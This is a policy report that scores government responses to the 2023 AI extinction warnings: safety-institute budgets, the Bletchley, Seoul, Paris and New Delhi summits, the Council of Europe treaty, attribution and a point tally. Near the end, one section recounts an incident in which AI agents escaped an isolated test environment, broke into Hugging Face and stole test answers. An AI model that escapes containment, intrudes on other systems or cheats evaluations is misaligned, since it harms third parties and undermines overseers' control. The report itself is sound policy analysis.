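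Of the $364 million, $134 million had only been promised, and $230 million had been budgeted or awarded. These figures don't show how much had been spent by 30 May 2025. The taskforce spent some of its £100 million on hiring people and running tests, but the government had originally promised that money for broader purposes. The British institute's £66 million was for a financial year that had begun on 1 April. At an even rate, the institute would have spent £11 million by the end of May. Grants to universities are usually paid out over several years.

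The $364 million total leaves out some public money, so the real figure is probably higher. For example, the US National Science Foundation announced $10.9 million in grants for research on safe AI in October 2023, but it had launched that programme before the pause letter, and a philanthropic foundation paid for part of it. European research programmes also fund work on trustworthy AI, a broad term that covers much more than preventing catastrophe.

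The request for public research funding scores the full 2 points at both dates because of the British institute. In May 2025 the institute had staff and was spending its budget, and as of December 2026 its budget is expected to grow. The American centre would score only 1 because its budget is small and it no longer publishes its findings.

### Compared with private investment

By Tom's Hardware's count, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta made about $410 billion in capital investments in 2025, much of it in data centres for AI. That is about 3,100 times the $132 million a year that these governments set aside for safety research (see table).

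The comparison is a little unfair, because Amazon's figure includes warehouses and because buildings and chips cost far more than researchers. The companies also fund their own safety research, which would count towards the safety total. Testing a model should cost much less than building it, so the two sums would differ anyway. But public programmes missing from the count cannot explain a gap this large, because even three times the public figure would be less than a tenth of 1% of what the four companies invested.

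Staff numbers give a better impression of what the money achieved. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 brief estimated that about 100 people worldwide worked full time on making AI safe. The British institute alone now employs more technical staff than that. Its yearly budget equals what the four companies invest in a little under two hours.

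## Summits, scientific reports and treaties

A national institute can ask to test a company's models, but it has no authority over a laboratory in another country. That is one reason Altman and Marcus had both asked for an international body. Between the pause letter and 30 May 2025, governments held three summits, commissioned a scientific report, opened one treaty for signature and agreed to create a scientific panel at the United Nations (UN), but none of this gave international inspectors the right to examine a model.

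### Bletchley, November 2023

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The EU and the 28 countries represented, including the United States and China, agreed a joint declaration. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, recognises the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. It mentions deliberate misuse, particularly in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and problems of control. It does not use the word "extinction", which Sunak, the summit's host, had used a week earlier.

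Despite this language, the governments agreed only to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop their own policies, support a research network and meet again in 2024. They accepted that their approaches might differ. They encouraged developers to be open about their plans for dealing with dangerous capabilities but did not require it, and no government had to test, report or restrict any model.

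On the second day, a smaller group discussed testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the EU, along with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The testing arrangement was the closest thing to inspection, but it depended on companies' consent and left out China, the main competitor of the United States.

### Seoul, May 2024

The same ten countries and the EU signed the main declaration at the next summit, in Seoul on 21 May 2024. In a separate statement, published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2024), their leaders praised the new government institutes and promised to coordinate research on AI safety. South Korea pledged to set up its own institute, and the governments planned a meeting of the wider network in San Francisco later that year, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *Major Commitments Launched at the AI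 Seoul Summit* (2024). That meeting took place in November.

The next day, ministers made a more specific promise to jointly identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be unacceptable without safeguards, and to develop compatible safety tests, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*. The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), available from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, again does not list China.

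This promise could have filled the largest gap in the companies' Seoul commitments, which let each company choose its own thresholds. Nine months later, the governments' joint statement in Paris contained no thresholds and did not mention the plan to agree on them.

### Paris and the turn to investment

France held the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. *France's AI Action Summit*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes a deliberate shift from managing risk to adopting AI. The summit had more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, compared with a limit of about 100 participants at Bletchley. President Emmanuel Macron wanted to attract money to the French AI industry, and France announced investment commitments of more than €109 billion.

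Von der Leyen's speech shows how far the agenda had moved from extinction risk towards investment. In 2023 she had read the extinction statement to the European Parliament. In Paris she said that leadership in AI was "up for grabs" and announced a plan to bring European investment to €200 billion. Her projects for speeding up the use of AI included a European equivalent of CERN. Marcus had also suggested a CERN for AI to the Senate, but he wanted it to work on safety.

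About 60 countries, including China, signed the final statement. The text, published by Digital Watch as *AI Action Summit* (2025), lists wider access to AI, jobs, energy use and avoiding market concentration among its priorities. It praises the earlier summits' work on safety, but the only specific risks it promises to keep addressing are those to "information integrity". It does not mention biological weapons, loss of control or catastrophic harm.

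The United States and Britain did not sign the declaration. The British government said it agreed with much of the text, but that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal sufficiently with national security. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, a spokesperson denied that Britain was following the United States. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, found it hard to identify anything in the text that Britain would oppose. But three days later Britain renamed its safety institute and emphasised security, which is consistent with its stated reason for not signing.

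The US government gave no official reason, according to the Law Gazette. CSIS reports that the government disliked the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety", according to *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU* in The Spectator. He also warned that too much regulation could kill the industry.

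A country could support AI safety and still refuse to sign. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign because it found the statement vague and unambitious, and Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity". Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye, which had joined the Bletchley Declaration, are also missing from the list of Paris signatories, though their reasons are less clear.

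France had good reason to broaden the agenda, since most countries have no company that trains frontier models and many have more immediate reasons to care about access to AI and its effects on jobs. But it could have added these subjects without dropping the work on thresholds.

The fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, continued in the same direction. The United States signed the declaration this time, as did China, but it contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Endorsements later rose from 86 countries to 89, plus the EU, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026). Leading AI companies also made two voluntary commitments, which Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*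 (2026) describes as a tangible result.

### The international scientific report

At Bletchley, governments backed a "state of the science" report led by Bengio. The British government told the UK Parliament that the report was meant to give governments a shared understanding of frontier AI's capabilities and risks. It later became known as the International AI Safety Report.

| Edition | Published |
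|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024, before the Seoul summit |
| First full report | January 2025, before the Paris summit |
| Two shorter updates | October and November 2025 |
| Second full report | February 2026, before the New Delhi summit |

Independent researchers write the International AI Safety Report and decide its contents. Experts nominated by about 30 governments and several international organisations advise them, and Britain's institute provides administrative support. The first full International AI Safety Report sorted the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society. It reported that experts disagreed about loss of control, which some considered implausible and others likely. It also described a dilemma for governments, which may adopt unnecessary rules if they act on early evidence but may be unprepared for a serious danger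 if they wait for proof.

The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations, and no government has to act on it. Senator Coons had mentioned the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as a model at the May 2023 hearing. Governments approve that panel's summaries for policymakers line by line, which makes it awkward for them to reject the findings later. Bengio's team does not need such approval, so it can publish faster and no government can veto a sentence, but governments can more easily ignore the result. The first full edition came out shortly before the Paris summit, and the governments that met there still left its most serious risks out of their statement.

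### The Council of Europe's convention

The only treaty of the period came from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU. It adopted its Framework Convention on AI on 17 May 2024, and the first countries signed on 5 September. The project began before the 2023 warnings, following a paper from December 2021. But the negotiators also drew on the Bletchley Declaration, according to the Council's explanatory report (2024).

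The final text closely follows the Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024). A country that joins must:

- assess and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law
- give people a way to complain if an AI system violates their rights
- consider whether to ban or suspend uses that it finds incompatible with those values
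- choose a body to oversee compliance
- report to the other members within two years, and regularly after that

Any moratorium under the third duty would apply to particular uses of AI, not to the training of powerful models, which the pause letter's signatories wanted to stop. Each government judges for itself whether a use is unacceptable. The negotiators were mainly concerned with discrimination, surveillance and threats to democracy.

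The treaty's full duties cover public authorities and companies working on their behalf. For other companies, a government must address the risks but can choose how, and the explanatory report allows voluntary measures. The Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly had always wanted the treaty to cover private companies. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Vladislava Stoyanova examined the negotiating documents and found that the level of protection had fallen during the talks.

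Some signatories have gone beyond the minimum. Norway has declared that it will apply the full duties to private companies. The EU will do the same through its AI Act, so the treaty adds few, if any, duties for frontier developers in Europe. Ukraine has instead chosen to take "other appropriate measures".

Countries do not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence at all. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticises the national security provision as a "blanket exemption". According to the explanatory report, other human rights law still applies to those activities. Research on systems that are not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A frontier model that a company uses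 only for internal research could therefore fall outside the treaty.

By 30 May 2025, 15 countries, including Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States, and the EU had signed the Council of Europe's AI convention. None had ratified it, the step by which a signatory agrees to be bound. Five more countries signed over the following year. As of 23 October 2026, only the EU had ratified it, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database.

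The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. According to the Council of Europe, it then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. Even if four more signatories had ratified it on 24 October, it could not have taken effect before 1 February 2027, so it is not in force in December 2026.

### The United Nations

On 21 March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first general resolution on AI, which the United States had proposed. It called for safe and trustworthy AI that would support development, but it did not cover military uses and did not bind governments. The *Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) credited the resolution with strengthening a global understanding that AI needs safeguards.

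In September 2024, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of non-binding commitments on technology. They agreed to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. An advisory body to the UN secretary-general had considered an international agency for AI but did not recommend one at that stage.

The General Assembly set up the panel and the dialogue in August 2025, after the two-year window, and appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026. The panel can assess evidence and publish reports, while the dialogue gives governments and others a place to discuss them. Neither can inspect a company, demand information or impose a rule. The resolution and the compact came with no dedicated budget for overseeing AI. The panel now has UN staff to support it, but it is still far from the agency Altman described.

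### Compared with the nuclear agency

The IAEA, the nuclear agency that Altman cited at the Senate hearing, has functions that governments have not given to any worldwide body for AI:

| Function | Nuclear agency | International arrangements for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Inspectors visit sites and check nuclear material | Institutes test models if developers agree |
| Standards | Detailed safety standards, mostly advisory | Governments promised shared thresholds in Seoul, but the Paris statement had none |
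| Reporting duties | Most countries must declare their nuclear material | Countries will have to report on their own measures if the Council of Europe's treaty takes effect |
| Response to a breach | The agency's board can report a country to the UN Security Council | No equivalent |

The IAEA's regular budget is more than €400 million a year, several times that of the British institute. The agency still cannot force a determined government to cooperate. North Korea expelled its inspectors, but other governments at least learned that something was wrong.

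Creating an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency would be difficult. Nuclear inspectors can weigh and seal uranium, but anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them. Inspectors could count chips and visit data centres instead, but Kaplan's disclosure about Anthropic's training runs suggests that a fixed compute threshold would miss some leading models. Governments would also have to let foreign inspectors see technology they consider important to their security.

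The EU's AI Office has some of the necessary powers, but only within the EU market, and it already counts towards the request for a dedicated regulator. The request for an international body therefore earns 1 point at both dates, for the summits, the network of institutes and the scientific work.

### Whether the summits were only talk

Plenty of evidence supports the view that the summits were mostly talk. Governments promised thresholds in Seoul but omitted them in Paris, and their later declarations were less specific about danger than the first. After Paris, some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for the series to end so governments could concentrate on existing work at the UN and elsewhere.

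The summits were more useful as deadlines. Before Bletchley, Britain persuaded leading companies to publish their safety policies, and it opened its institute during the summit. Many companies met the Paris deadline for the safety frameworks they had promised in Seoul, according to CSIS. Host governments also wanted something to announce, which gave officials a reason to finish their plans on time.

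The summits deserve only part of the credit for the institutes. Britain had funded its taskforce before it announced the Bletchley meeting, and the American institute was also part of Biden's domestic AI policy. The summits more clearly deserve credit for South Korea's institute, which the country pledged while hosting a summit, and for the network that connected the institutes. They most clearly deserve credit for Bengio's report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley and which has continued even as the summits turned to investment.

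## How much of this the warnings caused

On 7 June 2023, eight days after the extinction statement, Sunak announced that Britain would host the summit later held at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* cites the previous week's expert warning among the reasons for it. Few other measures have such a clear link to the warnings. Most governments that acted on AI in 2023 also had an older plan, a startling new product or a foreign rival to consider, and many would have acted without the warnings.

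### Four tests of attribution

Attribution is a judgement of how far a measure happened because of the warnings and would not have happened without them. Four questions help with it:

- Did the measure, or a draft of it, exist before the warnings began in March 2023?
- Did officials give the warnings as a reason for it?
- Does it deal with the dangers that the signers described?
- Did comparable governments do the same without the alarm?

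Attribution to the warnings is strong when most of the answers support it, weak when a similar measure would probably have happened anyway, and partial in between.

| Measure | Did it exist before? | Did officials cite the warnings? | Does it fit the danger? | Did others do it without the alarm? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British institute | Only as a taskforce with a different purpose | Yes | Yes | No | Strong |
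| Bletchley summit | No | Yes | Yes | No | Strong |
| US executive order | No, but related policies did | Rarely | In one section | Not the reports on training | Partial |
| EU rules for models | The draft law did, with a first attempt at covering general models | Yes, after citing new products | Yes, for the most capable models | In part | Weak |

### How Britain's reasons changed

Britain provides the best evidence because its taskforce predated both the letter and the statement, and the government kept explaining what the taskforce was for. The government announced it in a policy paper on 13 March 2023, pointing to ChatGPT and Google's chatbot Bard and asking the taskforce to "advance UK sovereign capability in foundation models". Industry had been asking for this. A month earlier, BT's chief data and AI officer had told MPs that Britain was in an "AI arms race" and could lose out to large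 technology companies and possibly China, according to Tech Monitor.

The pause letter seems to have changed little at first. The UK government's funding announcement of 24 April, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, does not mention the letter and describes safety largely as a way to give businesses and the public enough confidence to use AI.

The change came over the next two months. On 24 May Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei and discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats" (UK government, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI*, 2023). All three signed the extinction statement, which came out six days later. In June the government appointed Hogarth and said the taskforce would "lead vital AI safety research" (UK government, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*).

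The warnings changed what the British government studied much more than what it was willing to require of companies. In his October speech, Sunak said that because so many of the biggest developers had warned of the risks, leaders had "a responsibility to take them seriously, and to act". He then announced the institute, arguing that companies should not be "marking their own homework". But he said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand.

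A handful of documents is a small sample. Counting how often ministers mentioned extinction before and after May 2023 would give better evidence. Politicians also choose which reasons to give in public. Sunak hoped to make Britain a centre for AI safety (Boak and O'Brien, 2023, *Biden signing new AI order*). The warnings gave him a subject on which a country without the largest AI companies could lead. That ambition may explain why Britain hosted the summit, but without worries about safety, the summit would have needed another theme.

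Sunak discussed existential threats with three of the statement's future signers at the May meeting, before the statement came out, so that private conversation may have influenced him as much as the published sentence. Their effects are hard to separate because both carried the same message from the same people. A similar statement from researchers who could not get a meeting with the prime minister might have achieved less.

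The strong grade does not cover the first £100 million, which the government promised before the extinction statement. The warnings probably did not cause that promise, but they changed how the taskforce used the money.

The pause letter also led to a call for a summit. In April, 12 members of the European Parliament responded to the letter by asking von der Leyen and Biden to convene one. They wanted the Trade and Technology Council, a forum for the EU and the United States, to prepare the agenda. The Center for AI Safety timed its statement to coincide with the council's next meeting, in Sweden, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*. Sunak also cited discussions among the G7 countries, so some kind of meeting was likely. The warnings best explain why the summit focused on the most serious risks of frontier models.

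### Why Biden acted

People close to Biden gave several explanations for his executive order, but none featured the letter or the statement prominently. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told Boak and O'Brien that the president was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had learned that software could clone a voice from three seconds of speech. He worried about scams on older people and thought the government had acted too late on social media. Reed said Biden also got "plenty more to worry about" from watching a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine.

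Biden's interest in ChatGPT began around the time of the pause letter. His science adviser, Arati Prabhakar, demonstrated it to him in the Oval Office in March 2023, according to an article by Steven Levy carried by Ben's Bites. Levy explains the executive order by saying that "ChatGPT had stunned the world". Good Morning America's *Obama helped President Biden draft AI executive order* reports a ChatGPT demonstration in April and a lunch in June at which Biden discussed AI with Barack Obama. Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, said in Washington AI Network's *Exclusive interview White House Special Advisor for AI Ben Buchanan* (2024) that the administration had been working on AI before ChatGPT. It had published principles for AI in October 2022.

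The signers did reach the White House. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei met Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris in May, according to The New York Times. That spring Reed also hosted Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist who had signed the pause letter, as *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order* recounts. Reed was then starting to think people were not worried enough.

The order's contents are better evidence of influence than these accounts. Voice cloning explains why Biden wanted labels on synthetic content, and pressure from groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union helps explain the parts on discrimination. Neither explains the requirement that companies report on models that might evade human control through deception, which is much closer to what Bengio and Russell had described to the Senate. That requirement also followed the July commitments from several of the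 signers' companies.

Loss of control was probably not the main concern even in that part of the order. According to the summary of *All Things AI*, Geopolitics Decanted's interview with Buchanan, the threat comes from "evil people using AI" and not from machines that set out to kill everyone. Many signers also worried about misuse, so this doesn't rule out their influence. Biden would probably have signed some order on AI in 2023 without the warnings, but it might well have lacked the reporting duty.

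### What the European negotiators said

The order of events weakens the European case, which otherwise looks strong. On 17 April 2023, less than four weeks after the date on the pause letter, 12 lawmakers working on the AI Act published the summit appeal, as Reuters (2023) reported. In *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023), they wrote that they shared some of the letter's concerns and agreed with its core message that AI needed "significant political attention". They also promised rules "specifically tailored to foundation models".

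But the first reason the lawmakers gave for reconsidering their work was the arrival of powerful AI that anyone could use and its rapid improvement over the past year. Agence Europe's *AI Act, emergence of new artificial intelligence systems such as ChatGPT* gives the same explanation for their decision to postpone a committee vote planned for 26 April. Four days before the appeal, Table.Media's *Parliament to add general-purpose AI to AI Act* (2023) had reported that the negotiators rejected a moratorium. The proposed pause was still a contributing cause. Dragoş Tudorache, who led the work on the law with Benifei, called it "unnecessarily alarmist" but also "another signal" that the subject needed attention, according to DP Tribune's *EU seeks AI regulation*.

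Von der Leyen used the warnings to support a law she had already proposed. In the *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*, she cited the extinction statement, then reminded her audience that she had promised AI legislation before she took office. A few days earlier, in her *Statement by President von der Leyen at Session III of the G20* (2023), she told other leaders that "even the makers and inventors of AI" were asking for regulation.

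There is a somewhat better case that the warnings influenced the stricter duties on models with systemic risk, which negotiators settled after the extinction statement. The warnings may have helped Parliament resist France, Germany and Italy that November, since it is harder to leave the most capable models to a voluntary code after their own developers have called them dangerous. But the clearest evidence of influence is the negotiators' April letter, which came before the duties took their final form. The law as a whole would have passed without the warnings, and ChatGPT alone would probably have led Parliament to add something on general-purpose models.

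### Other explanations

The most important rival explanation for the policy response is the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-4 eight days before the date on the pause letter, so timing alone cannot separate the model's effect from the letter's. The signers were also reacting to these products. A minister who tried ChatGPT in March and read the letter in April might not have known which had influenced them.

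The content of the measures is better evidence than their dates for separating the effect of the warnings from that of ChatGPT. ChatGPT gave governments a reason to pay attention to AI, but someone who used it in 2023 would have noticed mistakes, cheating in schools and perhaps a threat to office jobs. It was unlikely to make them think about engineered viruses or models that copy themselves. Governments got those ideas from specialists, some of whom had advised officials for years, so the content of the measures does not prove that the public warnings were necessary.

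Earlier legislative projects explain the AI Act and the Council of Europe's treaty, but not Britain's institute. Competition with China explains why governments wanted domestic computing power and companies. It gives them little reason to test models for dangerous abilities, although officials can use it to justify keeping the results secret. By 2025 it had also become a common argument against regulation.

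Company influence is harder to assess because some companies' leaders also signed the warnings. If the critics are right that talk of extinction serves AI companies, the warnings were themselves lobbying. But *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) points out that the critics and the people worried about extinction support many of the same policies. The critics would therefore have asked for several of the measures even without the warnings.

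Lobbying is more useful for explaining the form of the measures. Companies preferred promises and cooperation to licences, and governments mostly chose the same. Where governments passed binding rules, companies still influenced the details. In March 2025 Benifei and other members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission expressing "grave concern" about the draft code of practice for models, which they considered too favourable to large technology companies, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025).

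### China's rules as a comparison

China regulated generative AI faster than any of these governments. Its internet regulator published draft rules on 11 April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The final version followed in July and took effect on 15 August, before Biden signed his order and while the Europeans were still negotiating. DP Tribune summed up Beijing's aims that spring as security assessments and agreement with the country's socialist philosophy.

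Under the final rules, companies must make sure public chatbots uphold "core socialist values". Services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment, and their providers must register their algorithms. The rules do not cover models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the Chinese public. The pause letter, by contrast, called for companies to stop training their most powerful models, whether or not anyone could use them.

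China is an imperfect control. Chinese professors signed the extinction statement, and a government that censors the internet has its own reasons to supervise chatbots. China had also completed rules on synthetic media before ChatGPT came out. Even so, China shows that a government could regulate chatbots quickly without publicly voicing alarm about extinction. This weakens the argument that the warnings caused Europe to regulate general-purpose models at all, but not the argument that they led to the British institute, because China's 2023 rules did not set up tests for loss of control or for help with weapons.

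### Public opinion

The warnings might also have worked through voters. Several American polls from 2023 show widespread concern:

| Poll | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | Concern that AI will cause human extinction | 43% at least somewhat concerned |
| Reuters/Ipsos, 4,415 US adults, 9–15 May 2023 | Whether AI poses risks to humanity | 61% said yes |
| Polling cited by the Future of Life Institute | A six-month pause, as in the letter | About 60% in support |

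*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) collects these results but does not give the samples or the exact questions. These omissions matter most for the pause question, because support for a proposal can depend heavily on whether the pollster mentions its drawbacks or the experts behind it. The pause figure also comes from a publication by the organisation that wrote the letter. The first two polls came before the extinction statement, so they cannot measure its effect.

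Public concern does not explain which measures passed. About 60% of Americans supported a pause, but no government imposed one, and Congress passed no law on catastrophic risk. The binding rules came from the EU, where lawmakers had begun work years before the warnings. In Britain, Sunak announced an institute to study the danger and told the public the same day not to lose sleep over it, which suggests he was not responding to pressure from voters.

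One explanation is that people can agree with a pollster that AI is dangerous and still vote on prices, immigration or healthcare. The public's concern may have made it easier for politicians to act, but the warnings influenced policy most clearly through a few officials and the experts who met them.

### Do the new institutions show fear of losing control?

Roussel and colleagues draw a much bolder conclusion from the same events. They list the letter, the statement, Biden's order, the Bletchley summit and the safety institutes, and write that "the perceived cost of loss of control is a concrete driver of state policy". Two of the seven authors, Aguirre and Risto Uuk, work at the Future of Life Institute.

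The claim matters to their argument because they use game theory to ask when self-interest would lead a country to stop developing superintelligence. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A safe victory is worth 1. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, in which case both states suffer a loss of C. The model also includes σ, the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence.

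Suppose the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1. Racing then gives a state an advantage of 0.15 ÷ 0.1 = 1.5 in the model's terms, and the formulas produce two thresholds:

- A state prefers to pause, provided its rival also pauses, if C is at least (1 ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e<sup>−1.5</sup>) × 0.5 − 1, or about 1.6.
- A state prefers to pause even if its rival races if C is at least (0.85 ÷ 0.15) × (e<sup>1.5</sup> − 1) × 0.5 − 1, or about 8.9.

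A joint pause could therefore hold only if leaders considered losing control at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. They would have to consider it almost nine times as bad before they would pause alone. Between those values, each state would pause if it trusted the other to pause and race if it did not.

The new institutions and rules would show that fear of losing control of AI drives policy only if four things were true. First, governments must have created them because of the warnings, which is well supported for the British institute but not for most of the EU's rules. Second, governments must have been worried about loss of control in particular, but officials often talked more about terrorists, criminals and hackers. Third, the measures must have required governments to give up enough to show how much they feared it. Fourth, the concern must have lasted.

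The third condition is the hardest to meet. A government that thought loss of control very unlikely could still spend £66 million a year on an institute, as a cheap precaution and a source of expertise. For such a government, C would be far below 1.6, and it would keep racing. A government would reveal much more about how seriously it took the risk by giving up something valuable, such as an early lead for one of its own companies.

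The fourth condition also looks doubtful. The paper describes institutions growing until 2025, but the latest government action it mentions is the Seoul summit of May 2024. By the end of May 2025, Trump had revoked Biden's order, the Paris summit had turned to investment, and Britain had removed "safety" from its institute's name. Roussel and colleagues concede that competition still dominates, which fits these events better than their claim about state policy.

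The United States did hold back its own companies in the summer of 2026. According to Nolan, Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar capabilities. These restrictions were costly, as the argument requires, but they concerned who could use the models and for what, so they are not good evidence that officials feared losing control.

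Fear might not be enough to bring about a pause. The Internet Governance Project, a research group sceptical of a pause, argues that every major government and company would have to take part in one, and each would have a strong incentive to cheat. Even if inspectors caught a powerful country cheating, the others could not force it to stop. The model's formulas include the temptation to cheat, but not the difficulty of verifying a pause or punishing anyone who breaks it.

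### The break-in at Hugging Face as a comparison

An incident in July 2026 countered a common reply from sceptics of the 2023 warnings, that nothing had happened yet. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated environment, reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw and broke into Hugging Face to steal the test's answers. Nolan reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

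Several measures followed, but many had already been in preparation:

| Date in 2026 | What followed | What was already under way |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | AI company employees asked for the means to slow development | Anthropic had raised the idea on 4 June |
| August | OpenAI paused some training | It had promised to stop at a "Critical" level of danger |
| 24 August | The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers | Its powers began that month under the 2024 law |
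| September | Subramanyam sought rules on containing models | The FRONTIER Act was already before the House |
| 29 September | Six companies signed the White House accord | Trump had set up voluntary testing in June |
| October | Britain promised its institute another £120 million | The institute had existed for three years |

The break-in probably brought the staff statement more signatures, and perhaps more senior ones, but the idea behind it was already circulating. The statement came out shortly after the incident, and Nolan describes widespread alarm inside the companies. But before the break-in, in June, Anthropic had written that the world would benefit from being able to slow frontier development or halt it for a time, according to the Internet Governance Project.

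Officials in Washington had also begun to address the security of frontier models before the break-in. They had considered a review like the one for new medicines, and later a voluntary review of up to 90 days. The president's June order cut this to 30 days, according to the Internet Governance Project. The accord that followed the break-in was also voluntary.

The White House did not act noticeably faster after the 2026 break-in than after the 2023 warnings, and both times the first result was a set of promises. The first company commitments came 52 days after the extinction statement, and the accord came at least 60 days after the break-in. These intervals are imprecise measures of the White House's speed, since officials were already talking to companies before both events.

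The break-in had a clearer effect on the details. The accord covers models that break into other systems, Subramanyam's proposal was about containment, and the European Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had. These provisions are much easier to trace to the break-in than Biden's reporting duty is to the pause letter. An incident gives lawmakers a specific failure to write a rule against, whereas the extinction statement left them to work out what might fail.

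The bodies that responded to the break-in in 2026 were partly a product of the earlier alarm. Britain could give more money to an institute that already knew how to test models, and the European Commission could demand answers under a law already in force. Neither the institute nor the law existed in 2022.

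## The count, and how it compares with earlier warnings by scientists

The response to the 2023 warnings scored 10 out of 20 points on the request list as of 30 May 2025, and 12 as of December 2026. In May 2025, only public funding of safety research scored the full 2 points. By December 2026, a dedicated regulator and the marking of synthetic content did too.

| Request | 30 May 2025 | December 2026 |
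|---|---|---|
| Pause or moratorium | 0: no leading company or government halted training | 0: OpenAI's pauses were short, involved one company and came after the window |
| Dedicated regulator | 1: the EU's AI Office had staff but could not punish anyone | 2: it can demand information and fine developers |
| Tracking of models and computing clusters | 1: the EU had adopted duties for models but not for clusters | 1: those duties apply but still leave out clusters |
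| Provenance and watermarking | 1: the EU and California had adopted duties that had not started | 2: the EU's duty to mark synthetic content applies |
| Auditing and certification | 1: government institutes tested models with companies' consent | 1: EU law makes developers test their own models, without independent certification |
| Liability | 1: the EU had adopted a law that covers some harms | 1: the same law, for products that reach the market after 9 December |
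| Public funding of safety research | 2: Britain's institute was spending £66 million a year | 2: the institute's funding continues and is due to grow |
| Institutions for disruption | 1: Canada had promised retraining money through an existing programme | 1: nothing adopted in the window went further |
| Licensing | 1: the EU had adopted a duty to notify officials of the largest models | 1: the duty applies, but developers need no permission |
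| International body | 1: governments had summits, a network of institutes and a scientific report | 1: the report continues, but no worldwide body can inspect a laboratory |
| **Total** | **10** | **12** |

Some of these scores could move by a point. The 2 for provenance could drop to 1, since it assumes that someone will enforce the duty. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) notes that the AI Office shares enforcement of the Act with national authorities, but 高 reported that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point, a step due the previous August. Canada's retraining money could arguably rise to 2.

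The total also weights every request equally. Someone who thinks the pause was the whole point of the letter can fairly call the result zero, while early signers who mainly wanted attention and some regulation have more reason to be satisfied.

### Other ways of counting

| What counts | 30 May 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All results | 10 | 12 |
| Only rules that already bind, and bodies or programmes with public money | 4 | 10 |
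| Only results with strong or partial attribution to the warnings | 5 | 5 |
| All results, treating adopted laws as if they already applied | 12 | 12 |
| All results, leaving out laws that did not yet apply | 8 | 11 |
| All results, treating the revoked US order as if it were in force | 11 | 13 |
| All results outside the EU | 8 | 9 |

In May 2025 most of the score came from promises, meetings and laws that had not yet taken effect. Excluding these leaves 4 points: 2 for the British institute's research, 1 for the AI Office's staff and 1 for the Canadian funding. By December 2026 the EU's duties applied, and the same exclusion removes only the points for liability and an international body.

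The result is very different when only the points attributable to the warnings are counted. Britain's institute accounts for 4 of the 5 points, because it funds research, tests models and does part of a regulator's job. The Bletchley summit and the scientific report it commissioned account for the other. The rise from 10 to 12 came entirely from EU rules that would probably have passed in some form anyway. The warnings therefore had their clearest effect on bodies with no power to compel companies, and a much weaker effect on binding rules.

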